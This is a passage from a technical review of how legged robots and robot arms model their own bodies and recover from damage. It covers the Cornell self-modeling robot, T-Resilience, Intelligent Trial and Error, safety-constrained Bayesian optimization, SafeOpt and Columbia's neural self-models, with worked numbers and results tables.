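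Each motion took about five seconds. According to Scientific American, the researchers allowed 20 minutes between motions, so 16 motions would take about five hours.

The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. When sensor readings no longer match expectations, or an external signal reports a change, the robot restarts the cycle from its best existing model. This time the program keeps the model's structure fixed and changes only the sizes of the limbs. *Resilient Machines* illustrates an example in which the program found the shortened leg and designed a new gait that kept the robot moving forward. The robot hobbled after the damage, whereas before it had thrown its body forward somewhat like an inchworm.

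### How often the model was right

*Resilient Machines* compares this method with two versions that used random motions. One performed all 16 motions before building any models, and the other updated its models after each motion. All three used about the same amount of computation, and each ran 30 times before the damage and 30 times after.

| | Random motions, modeled at the end | Random motions, modeled after each | Motions chosen by disagreement |
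|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the correct structure | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Mean model error, intact robot | 9.6 cm | 9.7 cm | 7.3 cm |
| Mean error in length of the damaged leg | 5.6 cm | 4.6 cm | 2.2 cm |

Choosing motions on which the models' predictions disagreed clearly helped, since updating the models after each random motion did little by itself. But 17 of the 30 runs still ended with the wrong structure. The remaining part of the damaged leg was 9.7 cm long, so the average error of 2.2 cm was about 22 percent of its length.

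The walking tests used the best model from the 30 runs on the intact robot, and every run after damage started from that model. A robot in the field would probably have only one run, which would have a 43 percent chance of finding the right structure if these results carried over. The researchers picked the best run by how closely its candidates agreed. A robot could do the same, but only by repeating the whole procedure many times.

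Robots can infer their structure more reliably by sharing candidate models. Bongard's later experiments used one physical robot to represent two or three, adding different small errors to its tilt readings for each. After ten rounds of modeling, none of the first six runs with a single robot had the right structure. When robots exchanged several candidate models after each round, four of the first six runs with two robots had the right structure, as did five of the first six with three. The tilt readings were probably cleaner than they would be on a working robot, since a person measured them by hand to 0.1 degrees.

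Bongard (2007), in *Action-selection and crossover strategies for self-modeling machines*, found that in a robot application, the motion that candidate models disagree about most does not provide the best new data, although in theory it should. In his 2009 paper, he attributed this to motions that leave the body balanced on two opposite legs, where a tiny difference in those legs decides whether it stays level or tips. A nearly correct model may predict a large tilt when the robot stays level, and the search then discards it in favor of a worse one. The program therefore also tests slightly altered copies of each candidate and penalizes motions for which the copies behave very differently from the originals.

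When Bongard calls such motions "dangerous", he means that they can harm the search for a model, not the robot. The penalty may also make the motions physically safer, because a body balanced on two legs is close to tipping over, but it does not measure how much a fall would damage the robot.

### Different bodies with the same readings

A model can match every reading so far and still be wrong, because different bodies can tilt in the same way. For example, a simplified robot might have a 14 cm body with one leg attached at its bottom left edge and another at its bottom right. One model could give both legs their full length of 22 cm, while a rival model has both lower legs missing and 10 cm of each leg remaining.

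If the robot turns both hips 30 degrees downward, the body rises evenly in both models, so both predict a tilt of zero. Repeating the motion at 10 or 20 degrees would add data that fits both models equally well.

Now suppose it turns only the right hip downward and lifts the left leg out of the way. The left edge of the body stays on the floor while the right side rises. For a leg of length L, the tilt is

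tilt = arctan[L sin 30° / (14 + L cos 30°)]

This gives 18.4 degrees for the 22 cm leg and 12.4 degrees for the 10 cm leg. The two predictions have a variance of about 9 square degrees, compared with zero for the first motion, so the program would choose the second motion. A reading of 12.5 degrees would then rule out the intact model.

With both hips turned down, the underside of the body is 11 cm above the floor in the intact model and 5 cm in the damaged one. A robot that had made only the first motion might keep the intact model, try to pass over a 7 cm rock and hit it.

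A body-height sensor could distinguish these two models without further motion. Bongard and colleagues tried different sets of sensors on the real robot when it had to infer only the lengths of its legs. In one typical run with tilt, foot contact and height readings, the estimates were close to the true lengths. In another, without height readings, the estimate for the left leg was badly off.

Even the second motion does not prove that the legs are short. Two full-length legs, each bent upward by about 10 degrees just beyond the hip, would also produce a tilt of 12.4 degrees, and the joint sensors would miss the bend, as they did with the bent arm. After damage, the Cornell program can change only the sizes of limbs, so it cannot represent a bent leg. It would fit the reading with short legs instead, and all 15 candidates could share this error.

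The ground can cause the same confusion. If the floor slopes 2 degrees to the right, every sideways tilt reading shifts by 2 degrees, and the search may change the modeled body to explain the shift. Bongard's 2009 version therefore adds two adjustable numbers to each model for a constant tilt in either direction. These can account for a slope or a biased sensor, but the tilt readings don't distinguish between the two.

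*Nonlinear System Identification Using Coevolution of Models and Tests* (Bongard and Lipson, 2005) distinguishes how well a model fits the tests so far from its true accuracy, which the program cannot observe. A biased series of tests can improve the fit while the model becomes less accurate. Choosing tests on which the candidate models disagree is meant to correct this, because a model that has specialized in the old tests should disagree with the others on a new one. Bongard and Lipson note that this works only if the candidates differ enough to disagree.

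### Gaits that exploit the model

Finding a gait was a harder test of the model than matching the robot's tilt readings. The program ran its gait search 30 times in the best model, and the robot performed the best gait from each search. *Resilient Machines* plots the predicted and actual end positions. The distances differed somewhat, but the robot showed a clear forward trend that was absent when it performed 30 random sequences of movements. Bongard said in The Engineer that "more often than not the robot starts moving".

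Like other optimizers, the gait search tends to pick options whose performance the model overestimates. Suppose it compares 1,000 gaits that would all carry the real robot 20 cm, and the prediction errors are random with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The largest of 1,000 such errors is typically a little over three standard deviations, so the winning gait would have a predicted distance of about 36 cm but still cover only 20 cm. Comparing more gaits would increase the winner's predicted distance without moving the robot any farther. Real model errors are also rarely random. For example, if the simulated feet grip too well, the search can find many gaits that depend on the extra grip.

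Bongard (2007), in *Synthesizing Physically-Realistic Environmental Models from Robot Exploration*, describes the motions used to build the Cornell model as gentle rocking. They showed where the limbs were but gave very little information about how the feet slid or how the body behaved when it landed, so the model could easily be wrong about both. The winning gait before the damage depended on these effects because it threw the body forward. *Resilient Machines* attributes the differences between the simulated and real gaits mostly to friction and to symmetrical poses from which the body could go either way.

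### T-Resilience keeps the intact model

In *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013) argue that a damaged robot doesn't need a new self-model. Their six-legged robot keeps the engineers' model of its intact body and learns which gaits that model predicts badly. If a leg is broken, a gait that puts weight on it will fall far short of the predicted distance, while one that holds the leg in the air may work almost as well as in simulation. The robot can therefore avoid using the broken leg without identifying which leg is broken.

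The controller describes a gait with 24 numbers, four for each leg. Each number can take five values, so there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible gaits. The algorithm starts with 100 random gaits and improves them in simulation over 1,000 rounds. Every 40 rounds, the algorithm picks one of the current gaits at random and the robot walks with it for three seconds, which makes 25 physical tests. A camera on the robot estimates how far it walked.

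The difference between the predicted and measured distances is the gait's transferability score, and a smaller difference is better. After each test, the program updates a statistical model that estimates this score for gaits the robot hasn't tried, based on when each simulated foot touches the ground. For example, if gaits that rely on the right middle leg repeatedly cover less distance than predicted, the model will predict a large difference for gaits that put weight on that leg.

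The search favors gaits that go far in simulation and have a small expected error. It also rewards variety, so the gaits don't all become alike. At the end, it considers only gaits with an expected error below 10 cm, so a gait predicted to go 70 cm with an expected error of 40 cm would lose to one predicted to go 45 cm with an expected error of 5 cm. The robot tests the best remaining gait and finally keeps whichever tested gait went farthest.

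Koos and colleagues ran the algorithm five times on the intact robot and five times for each of five kinds of damage. The table compares the algorithm's median gait with a standard insect-like gait over three seconds. The T-Resilience distances are approximations calculated from the published improvements.

| Damage | Standard gait | T-Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 cm | 76 cm |
| Left middle leg without power | 26 cm | 61 cm |
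| End of right front leg shortened by half | 25 cm | 45 cm |
| Right hind leg missing | 0 cm (fell over) | 30 cm |
| Right middle leg missing | 15 cm | 65 cm |
| Right middle and left front legs missing | 10 cm | 45 cm |

Each run took about 20 minutes, including roughly six minutes of physical testing. The new gaits often veered 10 to 20 cm to one side because the search rewarded only forward distance.

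The researchers also programmed their own version of the Cornell method for this robot. Each run took about 250 minutes, and they report that the method found no working gait in any of the four conditions tested, including the intact robot. Sometimes the inferred body was wrong. In other cases the gait worked in the model but made the real robot fall over or walk backward. This test was harder than the original, since the six-legged robot has 18 motors and its model had 30 unknowns, which the program had to infer from a noisy onboard sensor. The comparison also comes from the developers of the competing method. Still, it suggests that the Cornell results depended on a simple body and clean measurements.

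The intact model also helped guard against measurement errors. A simpler search, which tried small random changes directly on the robot, sometimes found gaits whose distance the camera software greatly overestimated. T-Resilience avoided these gaits because the measured distance did not match the model's prediction. Koos and colleagues describe this as a credibility check on the sensor. An optimizer can exploit errors in a measurement as well as errors in a model, and here the model and the measurement served as checks on each other.

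### Moving before the model is reliable

The conflict between learning about the body and protecting it is especially sharp in the Cornell method, because the most informative motion is the one whose outcome the robot can least predict. The worst likely result on a flat laboratory floor is an awkward pose. But on a ledge, one candidate body model might predict that a motion would make the robot lean toward the slope while another predicts a lean away from it, and this disagreement would raise the motion's score.

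In their earlier experiments, the Cornell researchers kept the joint angles within 30 degrees of the flat position because a robot without a self-model might harm itself. This limit doesn't depend on an accurate model, so it still holds after damage. But it restricts only the joints, not what happens to the body, and the researchers chose it for a robot on level ground.

The trials in T-Resilience are riskier because they are complete gaits, which the search has optimized for a body the robot no longer has. When the right hind leg was missing, about half of the 25 tests tipped the robot over. The software ignored these tests, so the algorithm learned nothing from them. Koos and colleagues give this as one reason it did no better than the simpler search here. The falls were the most important results for safety. Recording each one as a very large prediction error might have steered the search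 away from similar gaits sooner, although the robot would still have had to fall a few times first. The next case, a six-legged robot with a behavior map, also has to try gaits on its damaged body.

Disagreement among the Cornell candidates could serve as a warning that the self-model is unreliable. Across the 30 runs on the intact robot, runs with more disagreement tended to have a larger model error. The rank correlation was 0.425, so disagreement accounts for only about 18 percent of the variation in the error ranks. High disagreement is a good reason not to walk yet, but low disagreement is weaker evidence of safety because the candidates may share a mistake, as they would with the bent legs. Bongard's 2007 experiments show that combining parts of different candidates reduces their average error but makes informative motions harder to find. It also makes the candidates more alike, which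 would presumably weaken the warning.

The Cornell robot used disagreement among its candidate models to choose motions, but the models did not have to reach any level of agreement before it walked. It also designed its gait using only the best model. A more cautious program would try the gait in all 15 candidates and reject it if any of them fell over. With little extra effort, this would protect the robot from a mistake in one model, provided at least one of the others was roughly accurate.

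T-Resilience gives a more direct warning because it estimates how wrong the self-model will be for each gait. Engineers can also still inspect the body model they built. But the estimate covers only forward distance, so a gait that travels as far as predicted would get a perfect score even if it twists a cracked leg or swings toward a wall.

Neither method defines a safe set or limits the harm a trial can do. Bongard's 2007 work on modeling terrain shows how a robot might use a model to do this. A simulated wheeled robot drove slowly over a field of boulders, built models of the field, and then drove faster and faster in those models to find the speed at which it would tip over. Two of the models, picked at random, gave the correct limit of 9 wheel revolutions per second, even though such models rarely had the right number of boulders. For comparison, Bongard tested a deliberately poor model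 with a single small boulder. It gave a limit of 13, so a robot that relied on it could have tipped over while the model still showed a wide safety margin.

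## The hexapod that recovers by trial and error

T-Resilience starts searching for new gaits only after the robot is damaged. A later method, Intelligent Trial and Error, does most of the searching in advance. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014; published in *Nature* in 2015) introduced the method. After being damaged, their six-legged robot, or hexapod, typically found a working gait in about a minute, using about eight trials.

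### A map of 13,000 gaits

The hexapod has 18 motors, and 36 numbers define its gait. Each number can take 21 values, which gives far too many combinations for a damaged robot to explore. Cully and colleagues therefore sort gaits by the share of time that each of the six legs spends on the ground. They round each share to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible types of gait.

A program called MAP-Elites then fills in a behavior map using a simulation of the intact robot. It starts with 400 random gaits, then repeatedly copies a gait from the map, changes a few of its numbers at random and simulates five seconds of walking. It adds the new gait if the map has no gait of that type or only a slower one. After 40 million simulations, which took about two weeks on a 16-core computer, the map held roughly 13,000 gaits, each the fastest of its type that the program had found.

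This variety means nobody has to foresee the damage. For example, some of the stored gaits barely use the left middle leg. An intact robot has little reason to walk that way, but these gaits may still work if that leg breaks off. When the researchers removed the leg, many of the gaits that kept a high predicted speed after the robot's trials were those that had used the leg least.

### One update in numbers

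The robot starts adapting when its performance falls by more than a user-set amount. It tries a gait for five seconds and compares its measured speed with the speed in the map. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every untested gait, then predicts the gap between these two speeds for the rest of the map. It assumes that gaits with similar leg-contact shares have similar gaps.

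After the first trial, and ignoring measurement noise, the update for any gait is

new prediction = map prediction + k × (measured speed − predicted speed of the tested gait)

The factor k measures how similar the gait is to the tested one. It falls from 1 toward 0 as the distance d between their two lists of contact shares grows:

k = (1 + √5·d/ρ + 5d²/(3ρ²)) · exp(−√5·d/ρ)

The constant ρ sets how far the result of one trial spreads through the map. At ρ = 0.4, the value used for the hexapod, one trial noticeably changes the predictions for about 10 percent of the gaits.

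Suppose the map predicts 0.40 m/s for gait A, 0.38 for gait B and 0.30 for gait C. B differs from A by 0.25 in the contact share of one leg, so d = 0.25 and k = 0.75. C differs from A by 0.5 in each of four legs, so d = 1 and k = 0.06. All three are equally uncertain at first, so the robot tries A, which has the highest predicted speed. It walks at only 0.10 m/s, so the gap from the prediction is −0.30 m/s.

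| Gait | Map prediction | New prediction | Uncertainty | Score for next trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The uncertainty is √(1 − k²), and the score is the new prediction plus 0.05 times the uncertainty. The robot therefore slightly favors gaits with more uncertain predictions. It tries C next and measures 0.26 m/s.

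The search stops when the best measured speed reaches 90 percent of the highest prediction in the map. If that prediction is now 0.28 m/s, the threshold is 0.252 m/s. C meets it, so the robot stops searching and keeps C. With more trials, a matrix calculation combines all the gaps so that similar gaits don't count twice.

As with T-Resilience, the robot learns where the predictions for its intact body fail, but never identifies what broke. Skipping the diagnosis makes the method fast, but it leaves the rest of the robot's software without information about the damage. A collision checker built for six legs will still model all six after the robot has found a good five-legged gait. Damage that doesn't slow the robot, such as a crack in a leg that still carries weight, doesn't trigger the adaptation.

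The robot also rejected gait B without trying it. That was sensible if A failed because of a broken leg that B also uses. But if A failed because the robot's feet slipped on a wet patch, the robot would have ruled out a family of good gaits.

### Results on the hexapod

Cully and colleagues tested the physical robot 40 times in each of six conditions. The table compares the median speed after adaptation with that of a standard tripod gait, which alternates between two sets of three legs.

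| Condition | Tripod gait | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| One leg without power | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| One leg missing | 0.04 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| Makeshift repair of a leg tip | 0.12 m/s | 0.30 m/s |

In the four damage conditions, the median run took 66 seconds and eight trials. The paper's abstract gives the time as under two minutes, though 5 percent of these runs took at least 134 seconds. Only 2 of the 240 runs reached the limit of 20 trials without meeting the stopping rule. A T-Resilience run took about 20 minutes. *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) reports restoring a robot's locomotion in under an hour without training or a behavior map.

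The tripod gait is a weak baseline because it wouldn't be expected to work with a leg missing. Simulations in which the robot lost each of its legs in turn give a better comparison. After 17 trials, Intelligent Trial and Error reached a median of 0.26 m/s. Picking gaits from the map at random and keeping the best reached 0.21 m/s. Standard Bayesian optimization, which uses the same kind of statistical model but searched all 36 numbers without a map, reached 0.04 m/s. Most of the benefit therefore came from the map, and choosing trials selectively rather than at random added less.

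The map describes walking on flat ground, but in simulation the damaged robot could also use it on slopes. On slopes of up to 10 degrees, the robot found gaits faster than 0.2 m/s in fewer than 15 trials. On steeper slopes, it needed more trials and the results were worse.

### When the map has no answer

The researchers also tried the method on an arm with eight joints that moved in a plane and had to drop a ball into a bin. They damaged it in 14 ways, for instance by locking a joint at 45 degrees or giving it a permanent 45-degree offset, and ran each condition 15 times. In 12 conditions, every run brought the gripper within 5 cm of the bin's center, taking a median of fewer than 11 trials.

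In the other two conditions, only 60 and 80 percent of runs succeeded, not much better than standard Bayesian optimization. In the harder one, the method needed as many trials as Bayesian optimization and had worse median accuracy. Cully and colleagues explain that the map didn't contain the motions that would have worked because they were so different from those of the intact arm. The map stored one pose for each gripper position, favoring poses in which all the joints bend by similar amounts, so the program may have discarded an awkward pose that a damaged arm needs.

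A map built on a real robot avoids simulator errors, but it can have the same weakness. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) had a four-legged Unitree A1 learn a collection of walking skills from five hours of its own movement. They defined a safe set of upright postures by hand and penalized skills that took the robot outside it. They then damaged the robot and used Intelligent Trial and Error to choose among the skills.

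Grillotti and colleagues' method did best in 5 of 9 simulated damage conditions and 3 of 5 real ones, though the real robot had only two runs per condition. When whole legs failed in simulation, it did worse than a method that had learned eight skills, all close to the best possible. A large map of skills is only useful after damage if the skills fail for different reasons, and Grillotti and colleagues note that some of theirs relied on the same limbs, so one broken leg could spoil many of them at once.

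### The danger of the trials

In the hexapod experiments, the only measure of success was forward distance. If the robot flipped over, its camera software could report that it had traveled several meters, so the researchers replaced any distance below zero or above two meters with zero. Unlike T-Resilience, which ignored falls, the method therefore learns to avoid gaits similar to those that caused a fall, but it scores a fall that breaks another leg no worse than standing still.

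The first trial adds to the risk because the robot always starts with the gait that has the highest predicted speed, and that prediction assumes an intact body. Repeated trials are also hard on the robot. Cully and colleagues compared their method with alternatives in simulation partly because doing so on the real hexapod would have repeatedly worn it out or broken it.

The arm raised a similar problem, because its links could hit each other. For standard Bayesian optimization, the researchers first simulated each pose on the damaged arm and skipped those that would cause a collision. They left out this check for their own method because its map contained only poses in which the intact arm doesn't hit itself, so they considered collisions much less likely. But a pose that is safe for the intact arm can still cause a collision when one joint is stuck at 45 degrees. The check would also be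 hard to use in the field, because it requires knowing what is broken.

*Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors* (Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, 2016) measured how often the trials were dangerous. It simulated an iCub, a humanoid robot that costs about 250,000 euros, learning to crawl with damaged joints. A trial counted as unsafe if the total contact force on the robot exceeded a limit chosen in earlier experiments. With the original Intelligent Trial and Error, a median of about 29 out of 30 trials were unsafe. Most of the final gaits were unsafe too, so the robot would have kept crawling in a harmful way after the search ended.

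This result comes from one simulated robot and one force limit, and a different limit would change the figure of 29. It doesn't mean that nearly every trial on the hexapod was dangerous, but it does show how unsafe a search can be when it rewards only speed.

### Adding safety constraints

The simulator can estimate the forces of every gait in advance, but Papaspyros and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to solve the problem. Fast gaits for an intact robot often depend heavily on particular limbs, and they can behave very differently once one of those limbs fails.

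Their version uses the simulated forces only as a first guess. The behavior map records the contact force of each gait as well as its speed, and a second Gaussian process learns how far the real forces depart from it. The program then gives each gait a score:

score = expected improvement × probability that the gait meets the safety constraint

Expected improvement is the average amount by which the gait would beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero. The program calculates the probability that the gait is safe from the predicted safety margin and its uncertainty. For example, if the predicted force is one standard deviation below the limit, the gait has an 84 percent chance of being safe. If there are several constraints, the program multiplies the probabilities of meeting each one.

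The rule discourages dangerous trials but does not forbid them. Suppose gait A has an expected improvement of 0.10 m/s and a 30 percent chance of being safe, while gait B has an expected improvement of 0.04 m/s and a 90 percent chance. Their scores are 0.030 and 0.036, so the robot tries B. If A's expected improvement were 0.15 m/s, its score would be 0.045 and the robot would try A, even though A would probably be unsafe.

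Papaspyros and colleagues compared the methods under four kinds of damage:

| Method | Median unsafe trials out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Original | about 29 |
| Speed and force as separate goals | more than 22 |
| Safety constraint | fewer than 10 in three conditions, 14 in the fourth |

The constrained version found faster safe gaits than the other two, although the difference was not statistically significant in the fourth condition, which combined a locked shoulder with a bent elbow. Safety improved greatly with no apparent loss of speed, but 14 unsafe trials out of 30 would still be hard to accept on a robot that one bad fall could ruin.

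### SafeOpt needs a safe place to start

A stricter method, SafeOpt, tries only settings it can show to be safe with high probability. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) extended SafeOpt to handle several safety constraints and used it to tune the controller of a four-rotor drone.

The search begins with settings that engineers already know to be safe. After each trial, the program calculates a cautious lower bound on the safety margin. It also assumes a limit on how fast the margin can change from one setting to the next. Suppose a drone stays at least 6 cm from any obstacle at a tested setting, and changing the setting by one unit can reduce this clearance by at most 20 cm. Every setting within 6/20 = 0.3 units is then also safe. The program adds those settings to the safe group, tries one near the edge and repeats the calculation.

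Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, every trial meets all the constraints. The search also gets close to the best setting it can reach through safe steps. The proof assumes that the first settings are safe, that the safety margin varies smoothly within a known bound, and that the measurement noise is limited.

Damage can break the first of these assumptions. The hexapod's tripod gait would be a natural starting point, since it always keeps an intact robot balanced on at least three legs. If one leg is missing, the robot has only two legs to stand on for half of each cycle, so a gait that was safe before the damage can now tip it over. Papaspyros and colleagues say they did not use SafeOpt because a safe first set is hard to estimate when the damage is unknown.

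The smoothness assumption can also fail. If a bent rotor arm doubled the rate at which the drone's clearance can change, from 20 to 40 cm per unit, only settings within 0.15 units would be safe, but the program would still treat those within 0.3 units as safe.

The search could start from a behavior that is safe on almost any body, such as lying still. It might then never reach a useful gait, because SafeOpt can't cross a band of unsafe settings to reach safe ones on the other side. SafeOpt is probably more useful for carefully tuning a reliable gait than for finding one.

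### Recovery without resets

Intelligent Trial and Error also requires each trial to begin from the same starting state, as Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and Mouret (2016) note in *Towards semi-episodic learning for robot damage recovery*. This is easy to arrange in a laboratory, but a robot in a collapsed building has nobody to carry it back to the start, and each failed gait leaves it somewhere new, perhaps facing a wall.

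In *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*, Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016) let the robot learn while it travels to its destination. They still build a map in advance, but the map stores where each action takes the intact robot instead of how fast the robot goes. After damage, Gaussian processes learn to correct the predicted displacement and turn. A planner uses the corrected predictions to simulate many sequences of actions, and the robot carries out the first action of the best one. It then updates its predictions and plans again from its new position.

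The planner accounts for uncertainty in its predictions. If an action might leave the robot anywhere within a wide area, more of the simulated sequences near a wall will end in a collision, so the planner will tend to stay away from the wall. In the study's first experiment, which used a simulated wheeled robot, reaching the target earned 100 points and hitting an obstacle lost 1,000. The penalty is large but finite, so the planner can still accept some risk of collision. If the only way to the target had a collision probability p, the expected reward for a single step would be 100(1 − p) − 1,000p. This is positive for any p below about 9 percent, and the planner would take that risk rather than choose an action that led nowhere.

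The wheeled robot had to reach 30 targets in turn with one wheel running at half the commanded speed. With learning, it needed 22.3 actions per target, compared with 32.1 when it planned with the uncorrected map. A real hexapod with damaged legs also recovered most of its ability to walk and completed its task without human help. In these experiments, though, the robot had an accurate map of the obstacles, and an external motion-capture system supplied its position. A damaged robot in a real building would have to estimate both, possibly with damaged sensors.

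### Does a good short trial mean a good gait?

All of these methods judge a gait by a few seconds of walking. In *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, Kim (October 2026) asks whether a gait that does well in a short trial still does well when the robot keeps using it.

Before the tests, Kim ran each gait in a set on simulated damaged hexapods for twelve segments of 0.75 seconds and then for three more seconds. Statistical models trained on this data predict how well a gait will last. After new damage, the program picks a gait, tries it for 0.75 seconds and extends promising trials by the same amount. Between trials the robot uses the best gait found so far, and it never returns to a starting position.

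When selecting a gait, the original method, Intelligent Trial and Error, adds a bonus for uncertainty, so it favors gaits whose performance is less certain. Kim's program instead subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, which favors gaits predicted to do well even on a cautious estimate. Removing this penalty clearly lowered the quality of the final gait in Kim's tests.

Kim compared the methods on 108 simulated tasks in which a leg came off, lost its lower part or locked in place. A quality score from 0 to 1 combines speed, straightness, energy use and stability. The final gaits from Kim's program scored 0.106 higher on average than those from a method modeled on Intelligent Trial and Error, and the share of very poor final gaits was 27.8 percentage points lower. The final quality was also 0.086 higher than when the robot kept its old gait.

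A second score also counts how well the robot moved during the search. By this score, adapting had no clear advantage over keeping the old gait. When a leg had locked, the average score was slightly lower with adaptation, although the difference was within the margin of error. The old gait still worked fairly well in those cases, so the robot may have lost about as much during the trials as it gained from the better gait.

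The comparison gives Kim's program an important advantage. Its models had trained on the same three types of damage to other legs, and the program had data on which leg was damaged and how. The rival method used a map of the intact robot and had no information about the damage. It was also a simplified version with 24 gaits, so the result is weak evidence about the original method, which had 13,000.

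Trial and error may not explain much of the improvement. In 25 of the 36 tasks with a missing leg, the search ended after one trial. Kim's stopping rules allow this only if the chosen gait scores below 0.35 right after the trial, so stopping early indicated weak walking. Kim acknowledges that a good first choice may account for a substantial part of the benefit.

The original question also remains largely open. The models were poor at predicting whether a gait's quality would last, with a correlation of 0.38 between predicted and actual persistence. A version that ranked gaits by their early quality did slightly worse on average, but the difference was too uncertain to show that looking further ahead helps. Kim makes no formal safety claim and used no physical robot. If no gait meets the threshold for staying upright, the program still runs the one with the highest estimate.

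### Recovered motion and extra strain

The other October study, *Nine Trials to Recover* (Zhang, 2026), examines what recovery does to the body. Its benchmark uses simulated soft robots, each a five-by-five grid of blocks, some of which expand and contract to make the robot walk. Damage freezes 20 percent of these active blocks. The program has no behavior map and gets nine trials to adjust the timing of the active blocks that still work. If no trial beats the old gait, the robot keeps that gait.

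Zhang tested 75 new bodies, each with two patterns of damage, and judged each body by the worse of its two results. The main method, a form of Bayesian optimization, improved 69 of the 75. Among the bodies that the damage had slowed, it recovered 66.3 percent of their total lost performance. It clearly beat random search and three other standard methods, but its lead over another method that also used a Gaussian process was too small to be conclusive.

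Zhang then replayed the chosen gaits and measured how much the edges of the blocks stretched or shrank. Of the 69 bodies that improved, 50 deformed more than they had with the old gait. The average increase was only about 1.25 percent, and Zhang points out that deformation is not the same as material stress or fatigue. But Avtges and colleagues found with their plastic lattices that soft actuators can fail one strut at a time, so even a small increase could matter over thousands of steps.

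A stricter rule, which accepts a new gait only if it deforms the body no more than the old one, kept 48.7 percent of the average gain. That may be a worthwhile trade-off for a robot that has to last. But the rule can't make the search itself safe, because it can reject a gait only after the robot has used it. Of the 1,350 gaits tried across all the bodies, 656 deformed the body more than the old gait did. The benchmark also assumes that the failed blocks have already been identified, and it starts every trial with a fresh copy of the robot, so a bad trial never leaves the body weaker for the next one.

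## Body models learned from cameras and motion data

Intelligent Trial and Error can give a damaged robot a new gait, but the robot's collision checker still uses a model of the intact body. A neural self-model can update that body model too. Columbia University's Creative Machines Lab has developed several such self-models under Hod Lipson, one of the researchers behind the Cornell robot. The lab's robots start without engineering drawings and move at random while sensors record the results. A neural network learns from this data to predict where the body will be.

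### Three models of a small arm

In 2019, Lipson and his student Robert Kwiatkowski trained a network to predict the motion of a robot arm with four joints. The arm made about 1,000 random movements while software recorded 100 points along each, and the network learned from this data (Evarts, 2019, *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines*). After less than 35 hours of training, its predictions were within about 4 cm of the real arm.

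The arm then had to pick up objects and drop them into a container. It succeeded every time when the program could correct the arm's position between steps, but only 44 percent of the time when it relied on the self-model alone. The self-model was the same in both cases, so a perfect score may be due more to feedback than to an accurate model. The model predicted only the gripper's position, not the shape of the whole arm, so a planner couldn't use it to check whether the elbow would hit a shelf.

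Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, modeled the whole arm. Their network takes the four joint angles and the coordinates of a point in space and returns the signed distance from that point to the robot's surface, which is positive outside the body, zero on the surface and negative inside. For the training data, five depth cameras recorded a real arm in 7,888 random poses, and software merged the views of each pose into a cloud of surface points. Training pushes the output toward zero at those points and away from zero elsewhere.

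To touch an object, the planner starts with thousands of random sets of joint angles and adjusts them step by step to reduce the predicted distance between the robot and the object. To get around an obstacle, a standard path planner proposes movements and uses the network to check each pose for a collision.

In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson replaced the five depth cameras with one ordinary camera. Their network also takes a point and the joint angles, but it returns two numbers: density, which indicates whether the robot occupies the point, and visibility, which indicates whether the camera has a clear view of it. To predict the robot's silhouette, the program multiplies the two numbers at each of 64 points along each pixel's line of sight and adds up the products. Training reduces the average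 squared difference between this silhouette and the one software extracts from the real image. The researchers trained the network on 10,000 images and tested it on 2,000.

For planning, a second version of the network locates the gripper. This version was fine-tuned on images of the gripper alone. The planner rejects a pose if any part of the robot would be inside an obstacle, and it must be given the obstacles' positions in advance. With these models, a real arm followed a spiral and moved around obstacles.

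Besides video, the model uses joint angles from encoders and the rotations of the first two joints, which the researchers wrote into the program. If damage bent the axis of either joint, that part of the model would stay wrong, and the network would have to compensate in other parts of the model.

### Relearning after damage

In a newer Columbia study, *Pre-trained Image Generators for Adaptive Robot Simulation*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an existing image generator. Given one picture of a robot and a target position for its gripper, it draws the whole robot in a pose that reaches the target. The table compares how the researchers changed the robot's body in each study.

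| Study | Change to the body | Data for relearning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwiatkowski and Lipson | Real arm: a 3D-printed part made it longer and changed the gripper's angle | New random movements | Resumed its task with little loss of performance |
| Chen and colleagues | Real arm: one motor disconnected, or a plastic stick added to the gripper | 50 poses and about 8 minutes of training | Model matched the new body |
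| Hu and colleagues | Real arm: a 3D-printed bent link | 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images | Image error fell during retraining |
| Lin and colleagues | Simulated arm: upper arm bent by 30° or 45° | 30 or 300 movements | After 300, 76 to 79 percent of drawings were closer to the bent arm than to the intact one |

Columbia Engineering's *Robots Learn How to Move By Watching Themselves* calls the bent link "simulated damage", although the link was a physical part on a real arm. The researchers deliberately made all the changes to the real arms, and the printed parts weren't cracked or loose. So these tests show that a robot can learn its new shape, but not that a damaged arm is strong enough to keep working.

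Chen and colleagues' program also tries to diagnose the change by searching for the joint angles at which the old model best matches the arm's current shape. If one of these angles stays near 90 degrees regardless of the command, the program diagnoses a failed motor at that joint. If all the angles match the commands, it diagnoses a change in the body's shape. The bent arm described earlier fits neither rule well, because a 15-degree bend just beyond the elbow looks like an elbow angle that is always 15 degrees off. The program might therefore report a failed motor when the motor works.

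Hu and colleagues measured recovery only by how well the retrained model reproduced camera images, and they ran the spiral and obstacle tests on the undamaged arm. Their largest relearning set had 10,000 images, as many as the original training set.

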